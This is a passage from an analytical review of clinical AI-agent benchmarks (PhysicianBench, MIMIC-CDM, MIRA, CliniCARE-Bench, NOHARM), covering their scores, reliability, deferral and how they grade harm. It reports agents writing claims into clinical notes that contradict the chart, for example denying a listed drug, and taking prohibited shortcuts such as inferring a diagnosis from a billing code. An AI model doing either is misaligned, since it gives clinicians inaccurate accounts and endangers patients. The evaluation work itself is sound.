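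A clinician who approves every order could easily overlook a missing one, so showing the plan and the orders side by side would help. Software could also extract each action from the plan and look for a matching order before the agent finishes. Conditional plans, such as the one in the adrenal case, would cause false alarms unless the software recognised them.

PhysicianBench has the clear advantage of checking the record directly. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead grades the text of an assistant's answers across four requests from a physician, and infers from correct values that the assistant used its tools correctly. This works for looking up a potassium level, which an assistant could hardly guess, but the text of an answer is weaker evidence that an order exists.

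However, PhysicianBench's software mainly checks that the expected orders are present. An agent that also ordered an unnecessary scan could pass these checks, although the criteria for the written plan may penalise some unsafe additions.

### Scores and consistency

Liu and colleagues ran each of 12 models three times on every task. Pass@1 is the average share of tasks completed in one attempt, and pass^3 is the share completed in all three. The table shows seven of the models.

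| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^3 | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13% | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 35.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 5% | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 3% | 30.4 |

As in KlinikeBench, the scores are low partly because missing one checkpoint fails the whole task. Tasks average 6.7 checkpoints, so an agent that passed each one 89% of the time would complete only about 46% of the tasks if the failures were independent.

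Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 does better than Claude Opus 4.6 because it searches the record more thoroughly. GPT-5.5 made more tool calls on the tasks where it did better. But the number of calls alone explains little, since Kimi-K2.6 made as many as GPT-5.5 and completed far fewer tasks.

If GPT-5.5 had the same 46.3% chance of completing each task, it would complete a given task three times in a row about 10% of the time (0.463³). The reported 28% is higher because the model completes some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

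The formula printed for pass^3 does not match the reported figures, however. It scores a task completed in *c* of *n* runs as *c*ᵏ/*n*ᵏ, with *k* = 3. A task completed in two of three runs would then count as (2/3)³, or 0.30, and GPT-5.5's score would be about 34.7%. The reported values are all whole numbers, as expected if pass^3 is the number of tasks out of 100 that a model completed in every run. Liu and colleagues define it this way on the project's website.

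Pass@3, which should be the share of tasks completed at least once, has the opposite problem. With three runs, the printed formula can give only whole numbers for 100 tasks, but the reported figure for GPT-5.5 is 57.4%. This matches a different formula, 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)³, which gives only partial credit for a task completed once or twice. Once the formulas are clear, the three averages reveal how many tasks each model completed how often:

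| Completed in | Expected for GPT-5.5 if all tasks were equally hard | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three runs | 10 | 28 | 18 |
| Two runs | 35 | 21 | 12 |
| One run | 40 | 13 | 17 |
| No run | 15 | 38 | 53 |

GPT-5.5 thus completed 62 of the 100 tasks at least once. For 34 of those 62, the outcome changed from run to run, although the patient, record and instructions were the same.

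A hospital could use the agent for the 28 reliable tasks if it knew in advance which ones they were. The type of task is a poor guide, since GPT-5.5's pass@1 ranged only from 41% for treatment planning to 55% for diagnostic workup and risk assessment. Pass@1 varied more between specialties, from 29% in nephrology and urology to 59% in endocrinology, but these groups contain only 8 and 13 tasks. Three successes in a row are also weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that completes a task 80% of the time has a 51% chance of achieving them.

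Some of the 38 tasks that GPT-5.5 never completed may have a checkpoint that is too strict or wrong. Physicians' scores under the same rules would help to identify such tasks, but Liu and colleagues do not report them.

Administrative work shows a similar pattern. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 75 tasks, such as requesting an insurer's approval for a treatment. The best agent completed 28.0% of them in a single attempt and 18.7% in all three attempts. If every attempt at every task had had the same independent chance of success, it would have completed only about 2% in all three. When an agent had to do all the tasks in one session, the success rate fell to 3.8%. This contrasts with the result of Semenov and Dorofeev's long session, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

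### Newer models

PhysicianBench seems to have no results yet for models released since May 2026, and its leaderboard still lists only the original 12 models. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) reran the benchmark with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, first with standard software and then with software adapted to medical work. GPT-5.5's score rose from 38% to 45%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 36%.

These scores are labelled Pass@3, but 38% is lower than the 46.3% that GPT-5.5 averaged in single attempts in the original study, so the definition or the test conditions must be different. The gains from the medical software are easier to interpret, but they are small for a set of 100 tasks, and GPT-5.4's score on the subtasks fell at the same time.

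GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 would probably do better than GPT-5.5, but it is hard to say by how much. In KlinikeBench, GPT-6 Astra diagnosed more accurately than GPT-5.4 but took all the required steps less often. If this also holds for consultations in a record system, better medical knowledge alone will not raise the scores much.

### What the failure shares mean

Liu and colleagues sorted the failed checkpoints by type. On average across the 12 models, 50.4% were in clinical reasoning, 18.8% in action, 18.4% in documentation and 12.4% in retrieval. They conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck, much as ClinEnv does.

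In a closer look at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, most reasoning failures were incomplete answers, in which the agent chose a suitable treatment but left out the dose, the monitoring plan or a safety warning. Outright wrong conclusions, such as the one in the adrenal case, were rare. Documentation failures mostly followed from earlier mistakes, and retrieval failures from data the agent never requested.

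Claude Opus 4.6 also stated facts that contradicted the chart. In one case, it wrote that a patient was not taking a proton pump inhibitor, a drug that reduces stomach acid, although the record listed one, pantoprazole. GPT-5.5 more often reported what the record contained, though Liu and colleagues consider the two models' underlying clinical reasoning comparable.

The shares are weaker evidence about the bottleneck than they appear, because they depend on how many checkpoints of each type the benchmark contains. If it had 300 reasoning checkpoints and 75 retrieval checkpoints, an agent that failed a fifth of each would have 60 reasoning failures and 15 retrieval failures. That is about the reported ratio of four to one, yet the agent would be equally good at both. In the adrenal task, three of the six checkpoints test reasoning and one tests retrieval. The failure rate within each type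 would be a better measure.

The same problem affects Liu and colleagues' inference that the difficulty of turning decisions into orders is largely independent of a model's ability. They base it on action failures making up a similar share of failures for all 12 models, but if a model fails less often overall, the same share means fewer action failures. GPT-5.5 had fewer action failures than Claude Opus 4.6, as it did in every other category, so stronger models do seem to get better at placing orders.

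One mistake can also count several times. In the adrenal case, confusing primary with secondary disease caused at least two of the four failures, one in reasoning and one in documentation. The shares are not weighted by harm, so an unsuitable drug can count as much as a missing follow-up date.

Finally, the type of a failed checkpoint does not always show where the error began. If the software had cut the ibuprofen from the medication list in the invented kidney case, the agent would probably have failed a reasoning checkpoint because it never saw the drug. Conversely, in the adrenal case, the agent failed the retrieval checkpoint partly because it did not mention a diagnosis it had already retrieved.

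The 50.4% is best read as the share of failures that became visible in the reasoning, at least until someone checks the logs to see whether the model received the necessary facts. An agent that summarised its history would probably increase that share, because a fact missing from the summary would also first show up as a poor clinical judgement.

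## Comparisons with physicians: MIMIC-CDM and MIRA

AgentEHR and PhysicianBench don't include physicians' scores, so it is hard to tell how much of an agent's failure comes from the cases. Two studies of patients from MIMIC-IV gave physicians and models the same cases. Physicians diagnosed much better than the models in the 2024 study, but an agent called MIRA diagnosed better than the physicians in the 2026 study. Better models probably explain most of the change, but the physicians in the two studies also had different tasks.

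### MIMIC-CDM: four abdominal diseases

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, built MIMIC-CDM, a dataset of 2,400 patients who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the colon).

The model starts with a description of how the symptoms developed, which the researchers took from the patient's discharge summary. It can then request the physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging reports until it gives a diagnosis and a treatment plan. In a second version of the test, it receives all the relevant information at once and only has to make the diagnosis.

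The researchers heavily processed the raw records. They kept only the first result of each laboratory test, removed the radiologists' conclusions from the imaging reports and blanked out any remaining mention of the disease. They also excluded patients who had more than one of the four diseases and those whose history already named the diagnosis.

All five models were versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and a context window of 4,096 tokens. Hager and colleagues could not test GPT-4 because the rules for using MIMIC data prohibited sending the data to outside companies. Two of the five were medical models that could not follow the instructions for requesting tests, so they were evaluated only on the second version of the task.

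Four hospital physicians also took the second version on 80 of the cases. The researchers mixed in 20 patients with other conditions so the physicians would not notice the pattern. Three physicians in Germany, with two to four years of experience, averaged 87.5%, and one in the United States, with 29 years, reached 92.5%. The models scored 16 to 25 percentage points lower than the physicians on average.

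The models did worse still when they had to request the information themselves. The table shows their accuracy on the full dataset, in percent.

| Model | All information supplied | Model requests information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8 | 45.5 |
| OASST | 67.8 | 54.9 |
| WizardLM | 65.1 | 53.9 |

No physician took the version that required requesting information. The study therefore shows that physicians were better than the models at interpreting evidence someone else had gathered, but it does not compare how well each gathered evidence.

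The models often did not follow guidelines. WizardLM requested a physical examination for only 64% of patients, although the guidelines for all four diseases call for one. OASST, the best model overall, requested pancreatic enzymes for only 56.5% of patients with pancreatitis, which partly explains why it diagnosed 44.1% of them correctly.

Treatment plans were worst for the sickest patients. Llama 2 Chat recommended an appendectomy for 97.5% of the patients who had one and whom it had correctly diagnosed with appendicitis. But the models rarely recommended removing part of the colon when diverticulitis had perforated it. They also had trouble telling whether a laboratory value was above or below the reference range printed beside it. OASST, the best at this, recognised 77% of high values and 70% of low ones.

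### How the order and amount of information changed the diagnosis

Hager and colleagues presented the same physical examination, laboratory results and imaging in every possible order. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis varied by 18.0 percentage points. The largest differences for OASST and WizardLM were 7.9 and 5.4 points. The best order depended on the disease, so a hospital could not solve this by choosing one order.

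Extra information often made the diagnosis worse. Llama 2 Chat diagnosed cholecystitis 18.5 points more accurately when imaging reports were its only test results than when it had all the results. With only laboratory results, its accuracy on pancreatitis rose by 21.6 points. Nobody could select tests this way in practice, because choosing the most helpful one requires already knowing the disease. But the result shows that the models failed to use evidence they had been given.

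Some of the loss may be due to the small context window. The relevant information averaged 2,080 tokens per case but reached 15,023 in the longest, and the software had the model summarise imaging reports when a case did not fit. In the version with requests, however, average accuracy was 0.5 to 1.3 points lower without summarising, probably because some conversations reached the limit before the model had enough evidence.

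Newer systems may be less sensitive to how a case is presented. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Decision2Care, which assigns probabilities to a list of options at each step instead of writing out its reasoning. Changing the order of the options, the wording of the questions or the format of the record changed its accuracy by between −2.1 and +1.3 points. Removing the lipase and amylase results, the main blood tests for pancreatitis, lowered its accuracy on that disease by 54 points, while removing the imaging reports or the routine blood tests had no effect. The system apparently relied on the decisive results.

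Unlike those of Hager and colleagues, these tests did not change the order of the findings, and Decision2Care works differently from an ordinary agent. The amount of information still matters for recent language models, since all 17 models in ObGynLongBench did worse with the full history than with only the facts they needed.

### MIRA: an agent in a closed record system

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Kather, 2026) presents MIRA, an agent that runs on GPT-4o in a closed copy of a hospital record system. The 574 test cases are emergency patients from MIMIC-IV, each with one of eight diseases. The diseases are the four in MIMIC-CDM plus pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), pneumonia, urinary tract infection and pancreatic cancer.

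MIRA interviews a simulated patient, played by a second agent that knows the patient's history and home medication. MIRA can then request examination findings and tests, prescribe drugs, order procedures and admit the patient. According to The Decoder, it has eleven tools with more than 85,000 options in total.

The cases went through considerable selection. According to Kather's published replies to the journal's referees (2026), the team chose patients using both the first emergency diagnosis and the discharge diagnosis, which excluded those admitted under a completely different diagnosis. Physicians then reviewed 600 cases and removed 26 that lacked essential evidence, such as pneumonia cases with a chest X-ray from another hospital.

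The record system returns only the earliest result of each test, or "N/A" if the hospital never did it. For pancreatic cancer, the team also prepared summaries of earlier outside reports. MIRA therefore never has to search through years of notes or reconcile conflicting values.

One referee objected that the simulated patient's answers come from a discharge summary, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. A real patient would probably give a less orderly account. The team ran further checks on the simulated patient, which satisfied the referee, but both accept that only a trial with real patients could fully resolve the objection.

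### The physicians' conditions and the scores

The first comparison group had four residents and two specialists. After the referees questioned these physicians' experience, Kather's team added a second group of four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of experience, including work in emergency departments. Both groups worked through 311 of the cases, with one physician per case in each group.

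The physicians questioned the same simulated patient as MIRA and could request the same tests, but they used a graphical interface, while it called the functions directly. One referee argued that the task suited an agent better than a human. The team did not survey the physicians about how realistic they found the simulation, so it is unclear how much an unfamiliar system lowered their scores.

MIRA gave the recorded diagnosis in 88.9% of cases, according to The Decoder. If that figure covers all 574 cases, the sampling error is about 2.6 percentage points either way. Bao and colleagues report that the board-certified physicians were right in 225 of 290 cases, or 77.6% (95% confidence interval 72.4 to 82.0%). The 290 cases are probably the 311 shared cases, excluding the 21 patients with pancreatic cancer.

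The difference of about 11 points is approximate because the two figures cover different sets of cases. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) reports that MIRA was also more accurate than both groups of physicians when the team compared them on the same patients.

Part of MIRA's advantage may come from ordering more tests. It requested 51% of the blood tests in the original record, compared with roughly 28 to 35% for the physicians. A referee saw the extra testing as wasteful, but Kather's team points out that the extra tests were cheap and that MIRA did not systematically order more imaging.

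Another check also suggests that gathering evidence was the harder part for the physicians. A separate physician who received all the initial data for 90 of the cases agreed with the recorded diagnosis every time. If this physician did not know the recorded diagnoses, the cases were clear to an experienced doctor with that data.

### Drug orders and safety errors

The largest difference between MIRA and the physicians was in documenting the drugs that patients were taking at home. MIRA documented 95.2% of these drugs (92.6 to 97.4%), compared with 12.5% for the board-certified physicians (7.6 to 18.2%). Physicians got full credit for writing "continue home medications", but many listed only some of the drugs. The difference is weak evidence of greater medical skill, because doctors in a busy emergency department often leave the full list to the ward, and Kather's team does not present it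 as proof that MIRA is clinically superior. The result does suggest that an agent could usefully draft the list for a clinician to check.

MIRA also made mistakes in its orders. Duplicate treatments made up 4.6% of its medications, compared with 6.8% for the board-certified physicians and 0.7% for the other group. A physician who reviewed MIRA's orders for safety described three cases:

- MIRA prescribed ondansetron, a drug for nausea, twice.
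- It correctly started two anticoagulants together for a pulmonary embolism but did not say when to stop one of them.
- It gave a patient with diabetes extra insulin to lower a dangerously high potassium level. This was reasonable, but the order did not clearly separate the single dose from the patient's usual insulin.

The team found no clear medication errors among the treatments MIRA started for symptoms and other acute problems, but judged a few antibiotic orders unnecessary.

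All patients in the main test needed admission, so the team also constructed 80 cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, including some patients who could go home. MIRA did not send home anyone who needed to stay. This is encouraging, but 80 constructed cases cannot rule out an error that happens once in a hundred patients.

### Why the two studies disagree

No one has tested MIRA's physicians and models on the MIMIC-CDM cases, or the reverse, so the reasons the two studies disagree have to be inferred. The table lists the main differences between them.

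| | MIMIC-CDM | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 versions | GPT-4o |
| Diseases | Four | Eight |
| Physicians' task | Diagnose from complete information | Question the patient and request tests |
| Physicians' accuracy | About 89% | 77.6% (board-certified group) |
| Who judges the answer | Software, using accepted names for the disease | A language model, with checks by a physician |

The strongest evidence concerns the models. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Bao and colleagues tested newer models with MIRA-v2, a version of the agent that hospitals can run on their own servers. Of their 546 admissions from MIMIC-IV, 383 involved one of the four diseases in MIMIC-CDM, though the patients may not be the same. The table shows percent accuracy for these four diseases and three others.

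| Disease | Admissions | Decision2Care | MIRA-v2, GPT-OSS-120B | MIRA-v2, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 148 | 99.9 | 98.6 | 99.2 |
| Cholecystitis | 129 | 77.7 | 81.2 | 91.0 |
| Diverticulitis | 54 | 88.1 | 90.7 | 95.6 |
| Pancreatitis | 52 | 91.5 | 94.2 | 98.1 |
| Pneumonia | 21 | 45.7 | 37.1 | 53.3 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 15 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 84.0 |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | 7 | 42.9 | 22.9 | 40.0 |
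| All 12 diseases | 546 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 91.7 |

In 2024, OASST diagnosed 82.0% of appendicitis cases and 44.1% of pancreatitis cases when it had to request the information. Differences in case selection and software are unlikely to explain all of the rise in pancreatitis accuracy to more than 90%. Most of Decision2Care's wrong answers in cholecystitis cases were still diagnoses of gallstones without inflammation, the same mistake one of the medical models made in MIMIC-CDM.

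The physicians in the two studies also had different tasks, which probably contributed to the difference in their scores. The models in MIMIC-CDM were 11 to 13 percentage points less accurate when they had to request information themselves. If that study's physicians had lost as much, their accuracy would have fallen from 89% to between 76 and 78%, close to what the board-certified physicians scored in the MIRA study. This is a rough guess, since physicians may be better than those models at choosing tests and the diseases differ between the studies.

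MIRA's absolute score may be somewhat too high. Bao and colleagues excluded admissions whose history revealed the diagnosis, and their set contains only 15 patients with pulmonary embolism and 18 with urinary tract infection, compared with 90 and 49 in the MIRA study. If the exclusion explains most of this difference, many of the histories used for MIRA's simulated patients contained the diagnosis. The physicians questioned the same simulated patients, so this would not necessarily have favoured MIRA. Kather's team acknowledges that GPT-4o's training data may also have included MIMIC-IV, which would have helped MIRA but not the physicians.

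Neither study tests agents on long, raw records, so neither shows whether an agent's advantage would hold there. A third comparison used less prepared data. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers presented emergency cases from Beth Israel to OpenAI's o1-preview exactly as they appeared in the record. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) reports that the model did better overall than two experienced physicians who had the same information. Its advantage therefore did not depend on anyone cleaning up the cases first. But these were early emergency cases with limited information, so they do not show how well a model finds a decisive fact in years of records.

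### What an average advantage says about autonomy

In MIRA's simulation, the agent was more accurate on average than physicians at diagnosing patients with one of these eight diseases. This weakens the argument that autonomous agents would diagnose less accurately than the physicians they replace. Hospitals would still need to know how the agent handles patients outside the test and how serious its errors are.

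Every patient in both main comparisons had one of a few diseases. An agent that diagnosed appendicitis too readily would do well in such a test but could send healthy people to surgery in a real emergency department. Hager and colleagues relied mainly on accuracy for each disease because they thought measures based on false positives could be misleading in a dataset with so few conditions.

An average can also hide failures in a rare but dangerous disease. Subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, accounts for 7 of the 546 admissions in Bao and colleagues' test. An agent that missed all seven would lose only 1.3 percentage points of overall accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall score but was right in 40% of its attempts at these cases. Every system scored below 45% on them, so the cases or the scoring may partly explain the low scores, and seven patients are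 too few for a reliable estimate.

Like F1, accuracy weights all mistakes equally. An agent could make half as many mistakes as physicians and still cause more harm if more of its mistakes were as serious as missing a brain bleed. The comparisons neither show that this happens nor rule it out.

Hospitals also rarely have to choose between an agent and one physician working alone. Emergency physicians can ask a colleague, examine the patient again or wait to see how symptoms develop, none of which the simulation allowed. Kather's team suggests that agents could prepare orders that stay pending until a physician approves them. The study did not test this arrangement, so it does not show how many of MIRA's errors a physician would catch or how often the physician would wrongly overrule MIRA.

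## When an agent should hand over, and how harm is measured

A hospital can also let an agent decide some cases alone and pass the rest to a clinician, which is called selective autonomy. Two numbers describe how well this works. The answer rate is the share of cases the agent decides itself, and the error among answered cases is the share of those decisions that are wrong. If an agent decides 60 of 100 cases and gets 3 wrong, its answer rate is 60% and its error among answered cases is 3 / 60, or 5%. Dividing the 3 errors by all 100 cases would understate the agent's error rate, because a clinician decided the other 40.

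### Why confidence has to track errors

Suppose this agent would have made 20 errors if it had answered all 100 cases. It avoided 17 of them by handing over 40 cases, so it must have been much less confident in the cases it would have got wrong. If its confidence had been unrelated to its errors, the 40 cases it handed over would have contained only about 8 errors. The agent would then have got about 12 of its 60 answers wrong, which is still 20%, so handing over would not have made its own decisions safer.

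An agent's confidence can only reflect what is in its context window. In the invented heparin case, an agent whose summary has lost the platelet counts may be very confident in recommending more heparin, since a clot after a hip replacement is common and has a well-known treatment. A stricter confidence threshold would not catch this error, because the missing platelet counts were the reason to doubt the recommendation.

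A summary that records gaps and open questions gives the agent a reason to hand over. RetroSum prompts its summariser to leave out anything missing or unclear, which removes this information.

### A benchmark in which handing over can be the right answer

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, tested whether agents recognise when a record cannot settle a question. Most of the researchers work at the company Scale AI. The benchmark's tasks are audits, so they ask what happened to a patient and not what to do next. Clinicians developed 25 scenarios, and the researchers applied each one to 30 patients from MIMIC-IV, which gives 750 cases. The agent must choose one of four verdicts:

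- yes
- no
- indeterminate, because the record lacks the necessary data
- indeterminate, because the data are there but allow more than one reading.

In one scenario, the agent must decide whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The answer is yes if creatinine rose by at least 0.3 mg/dL or to at least 1.5 times its earlier level. Answering no requires at least two measurements in the 48 hours, since a single one could miss the peak. With fewer, the correct verdict is that data are missing. If the patient is on long-term dialysis, creatinine no longer shows how well the kidneys work, so the correct verdict is that the case is ambiguous.

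The agent reads the record through tools for notes, laboratory results, drugs and other categories. It can also run calculations and search guidelines and policies. The software logs every call, so graders can check how the agent investigated as well as what it concluded. They score whether the evidence supports each claim, whether the agent consulted the required sources and policies, and whether it took a shortcut the clinicians had prohibited.

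Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) produced the answer key by majority vote. They agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183, and clinicians decided the other 11. Clinicians who reviewed a sample agreed with the key in all 46 unanimous cases but only 18 of 24 split ones. If these rates hold for the whole benchmark, about 6% of the key is wrong. The clinicians worked from the models' reports, not the record itself, so they would probably have missed any fact that all three models overlooked.

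### Results for 16 systems

The table shows percentages, except for calibration error, which is in percentage points. "No shortcut" is the share of cases with a correct verdict and no prohibited shortcut. "Wrongly answered" is the share of indeterminate cases that the agent answered yes or no, and "wrongly deferred" is the share of yes and no cases that it called indeterminate.

| Model | Correct | Correct, no shortcut | Wrongly answered | Wrongly deferred | Calibration error |
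|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1 | 71.3 | 38.7 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6 | 70.0 | 32.0 | 10.5 | 6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9 | 65.6 | 30.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 |
| GLM 5.2 | 73.6 | 64.8 | 42.0 | 7.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2 | 67.5 | 31.3 | 12.0 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.9 | 59.1 | 38.0 | 7.3 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7 | 57.9 | 21.3 | 11.2 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.9 | 60.0 | 42.0 | 7.5 | 26.2 |
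| GPT-5.4 | 71.1 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 11.2 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.7 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 7.8 | 21.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.7 | 58.7 | 40.7 | 9.7 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8 | 60.8 | 39.3 | 16.5 | 22.9 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 66.5 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 10.5 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4 | 56.1 | 52.7 | 12.2 | 21.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9 | 54.7 | 55.3 | 10.5 | 19.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3 | 53.1 | 46.0 | 14.0 | 18.7 |

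GPT-5.5 helped produce the answer key and graded some of the other measures, so its half-point lead over Claude Opus 5 is weak evidence that it performed better.

Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system defers too rarely, because each one wrongly answered at a higher rate than it wrongly deferred. But these rates are calculated over groups of different sizes. The published percentages fit 150 indeterminate cases, which called for deferral, and 600 that the record could settle. On these numbers, Claude Opus 5 deferred up to 102 of the 150 and 63 of the 600. That is about 165 deferrals when only 150 cases called for one, so its main problem was deferring the wrong cases.

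By the same numbers, GPT-5.5 answered yes or no in about 612 of the 750 cases, or 82%. At least 58 of those answers were wrong because the case was indeterminate. Its error rate among answered cases was between 9% and 22%, depending on how many of its deferrals gave the right reason. The rate was probably nearer 22%, because 9% would mean GPT-5.5 gave the wrong reason for most of its justified deferrals. The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases, so both the answer rate and the error rate could differ in ordinary work.

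Agents may have given some wrong answers because they did not know the decision rules. The models that produced the answer key received the full rules, while the agents received only the question. In the kidney scenario, the question does not mention that answering "no" requires two measurements. An agent that found one normal value and answered "no" would count as wrong, although many clinicians might accept its answer.

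### Whether the agents' confidence is useful

Each agent also stated how confident it was in its verdict. To calculate the calibration error, Chatrath and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. If an agent is 95% confident in a group of answers and 70% of them are correct, the gap is 25 percentage points.

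The average gap ranged from 4.6 points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 26.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, although the two models' accuracy differed by only two points. The three Gemini models used only a few confidence values, which makes it hard to set a useful threshold for them.

A low calibration error is not enough for selective autonomy. An agent that stated 74% confidence in every case and was right 74% of the time would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence would not help identify which cases to hand over. A hospital would need to know how quickly the error rate among answered cases falls as the confidence threshold rises.

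Another option is to run the agent several times and hand over whenever the answers differ. In a harder subset of 148 cases, each run three times, GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict all three times in 77.0% of cases, and the same wrong verdict in 13.5% of all cases. Accepting only unanimous verdicts would have reduced the share of wrong verdicts from 28% for a single run to 18%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, 30% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. Agreement between runs therefore helps somewhat, but it cannot catch an error that the agent makes every time.

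### Correct verdicts from poor investigations

Some of every system's correct verdicts depended on a prohibited shortcut, such as inferring a diagnosis from a billing code alone or treating the time a doctor ordered a scan as the time it took place. About one in sixteen of GPT-5.5's correct verdicts involved a shortcut, compared with one in five for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A hospital should still care about these verdicts, because the same shortcut may give the wrong answer for the next patient.

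Chatrath and colleagues describe a patient with cirrhosis who came to hospital with hepatic encephalopathy, which is confusion caused by liver failure. An infection of the fluid in the abdomen can trigger it, and doctors test for this by taking a sample of the fluid. The record contains no such test, so nobody can confirm or rule out the infection, and the correct verdict is that data are missing.

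Thirteen of the 16 systems nevertheless answered yes or no, with a stated confidence of 78 to 100%. Seven of them answered that the patient did not have the infection, which amounts to treating a missing test as a negative result. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer noted that the patient should have had the test but was still a definite no.

The three systems with the correct verdict were DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Plus, whose stated confidence was 0%, 95% and 50% respectively. None documented any of the five steps that the clinicians required. A clinician who received these cases would have learned that data were missing, but not how the agent had reached that conclusion.

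Agents often seem to find more evidence than they report. They queried 69 to 90% of the required sources, but their reports covered only 60 to 84% of the required findings. The two measures are not directly comparable, because an agent can query the right table and still miss the value it needs. At least 98% of the record numbers that agents cited came from data they had retrieved, so invented sources were rare. The cited evidence supported 87 to 97% of their individual claims. Most of the other claims could not be verified, and a minority contradicted the record.

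The agents used policies less thoroughly. Most of the policy documents they cited applied to the case, but they cited only 41 to 70% of the applicable ones. Removing all the policies did not reliably change accuracy in the five systems tested. The models may have learned the rules in training, or they may have made the decision first and added the citation afterwards. With 148 cases per system, the test could also have missed a difference of a few points.

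### NOHARM: grading errors by severity

CliniCARE-Bench counts every wrong verdict equally, regardless of the consequences for the patient. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) grades errors by the harm they could cause. The current version, from 2026, has 100 cases from electronic consultations at Stanford, the same kind of source as PhysicianBench. Each case also has ten variants, which change details that should not affect the advice.

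Eight language models proposed possible actions for each case, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to the emergency department. After merging similar proposals, the researchers had a list of 4,249 actions. Three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9:

| Score | Judgement | What counts as an error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Severe |
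| 8 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Moderate |
| 7 | Appropriate | Leaving it out | Mild |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Nothing | None |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Mild |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Moderate |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Recommending it | Severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. The answer key consists of specialists' judgements, so it avoids the objection to recorded care. But the list may lack an important action that none of the eight models proposed, and a system would then not be penalised for leaving it out.

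In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the dose more slowly, with drugs to prevent another reaction.

The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9 to 24.6% across 20 language models and four clinical search tools. The search tools, which look up medical sources before they answer, had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* and ICT&Health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* (2026), both press reports on the study's first version, give a maximum of 22.2%. ICT&Health puts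 omissions at 76.6% of errors.

The researchers also scored a hypothetical doctor who does nothing, and this produced a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. Doing nothing can only cause omissions, so about 37% of cases contained an action that all three physicians considered critical. The worst model made potentially severe errors in 24.6% of cases. If about 80% of those errors were omissions, it left out a critical action in roughly half of the cases that had one.

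The grading probably exaggerates the share of omissions somewhat. The model that graded the answers often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned follow-up or advice to the patient. General models also scored better when the prompt asked for a complete plan. A clinician may fill in such details without thinking, but if an agent acts alone, nobody will place an order that it only implies.

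Two later benchmarks use similar ideas. *IatroBench* (2026) scored harm from omissions and from harmful advice separately for six models. Average omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while harm from harmful advice never exceeded 0.61. Claude Opus had the lowest omission harm, but it also did the scoring. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) replaces the physicians with a group of language models to make grading cheaper. Judge models were poor at detecting omissions in clinical notes, so the jury's grading of omissions in particular would need checking against physicians' grading.

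None of these results account for the information an agent loses while reading a record. NOHARM gives the model a short written case, and the researchers added details where necessary. An agent working from a raw record could make the same omissions, and could make others because it missed a fact in the record or a summary left it out. The cases are also mostly low-urgency outpatient problems, so the rates may differ in a hospital ward.

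### What happens after the handover

The error rate among the cases an agent answers leaves out the cases it hands to a clinician, who can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues tested 101 generalist physicians on the NOHARM cases. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked.

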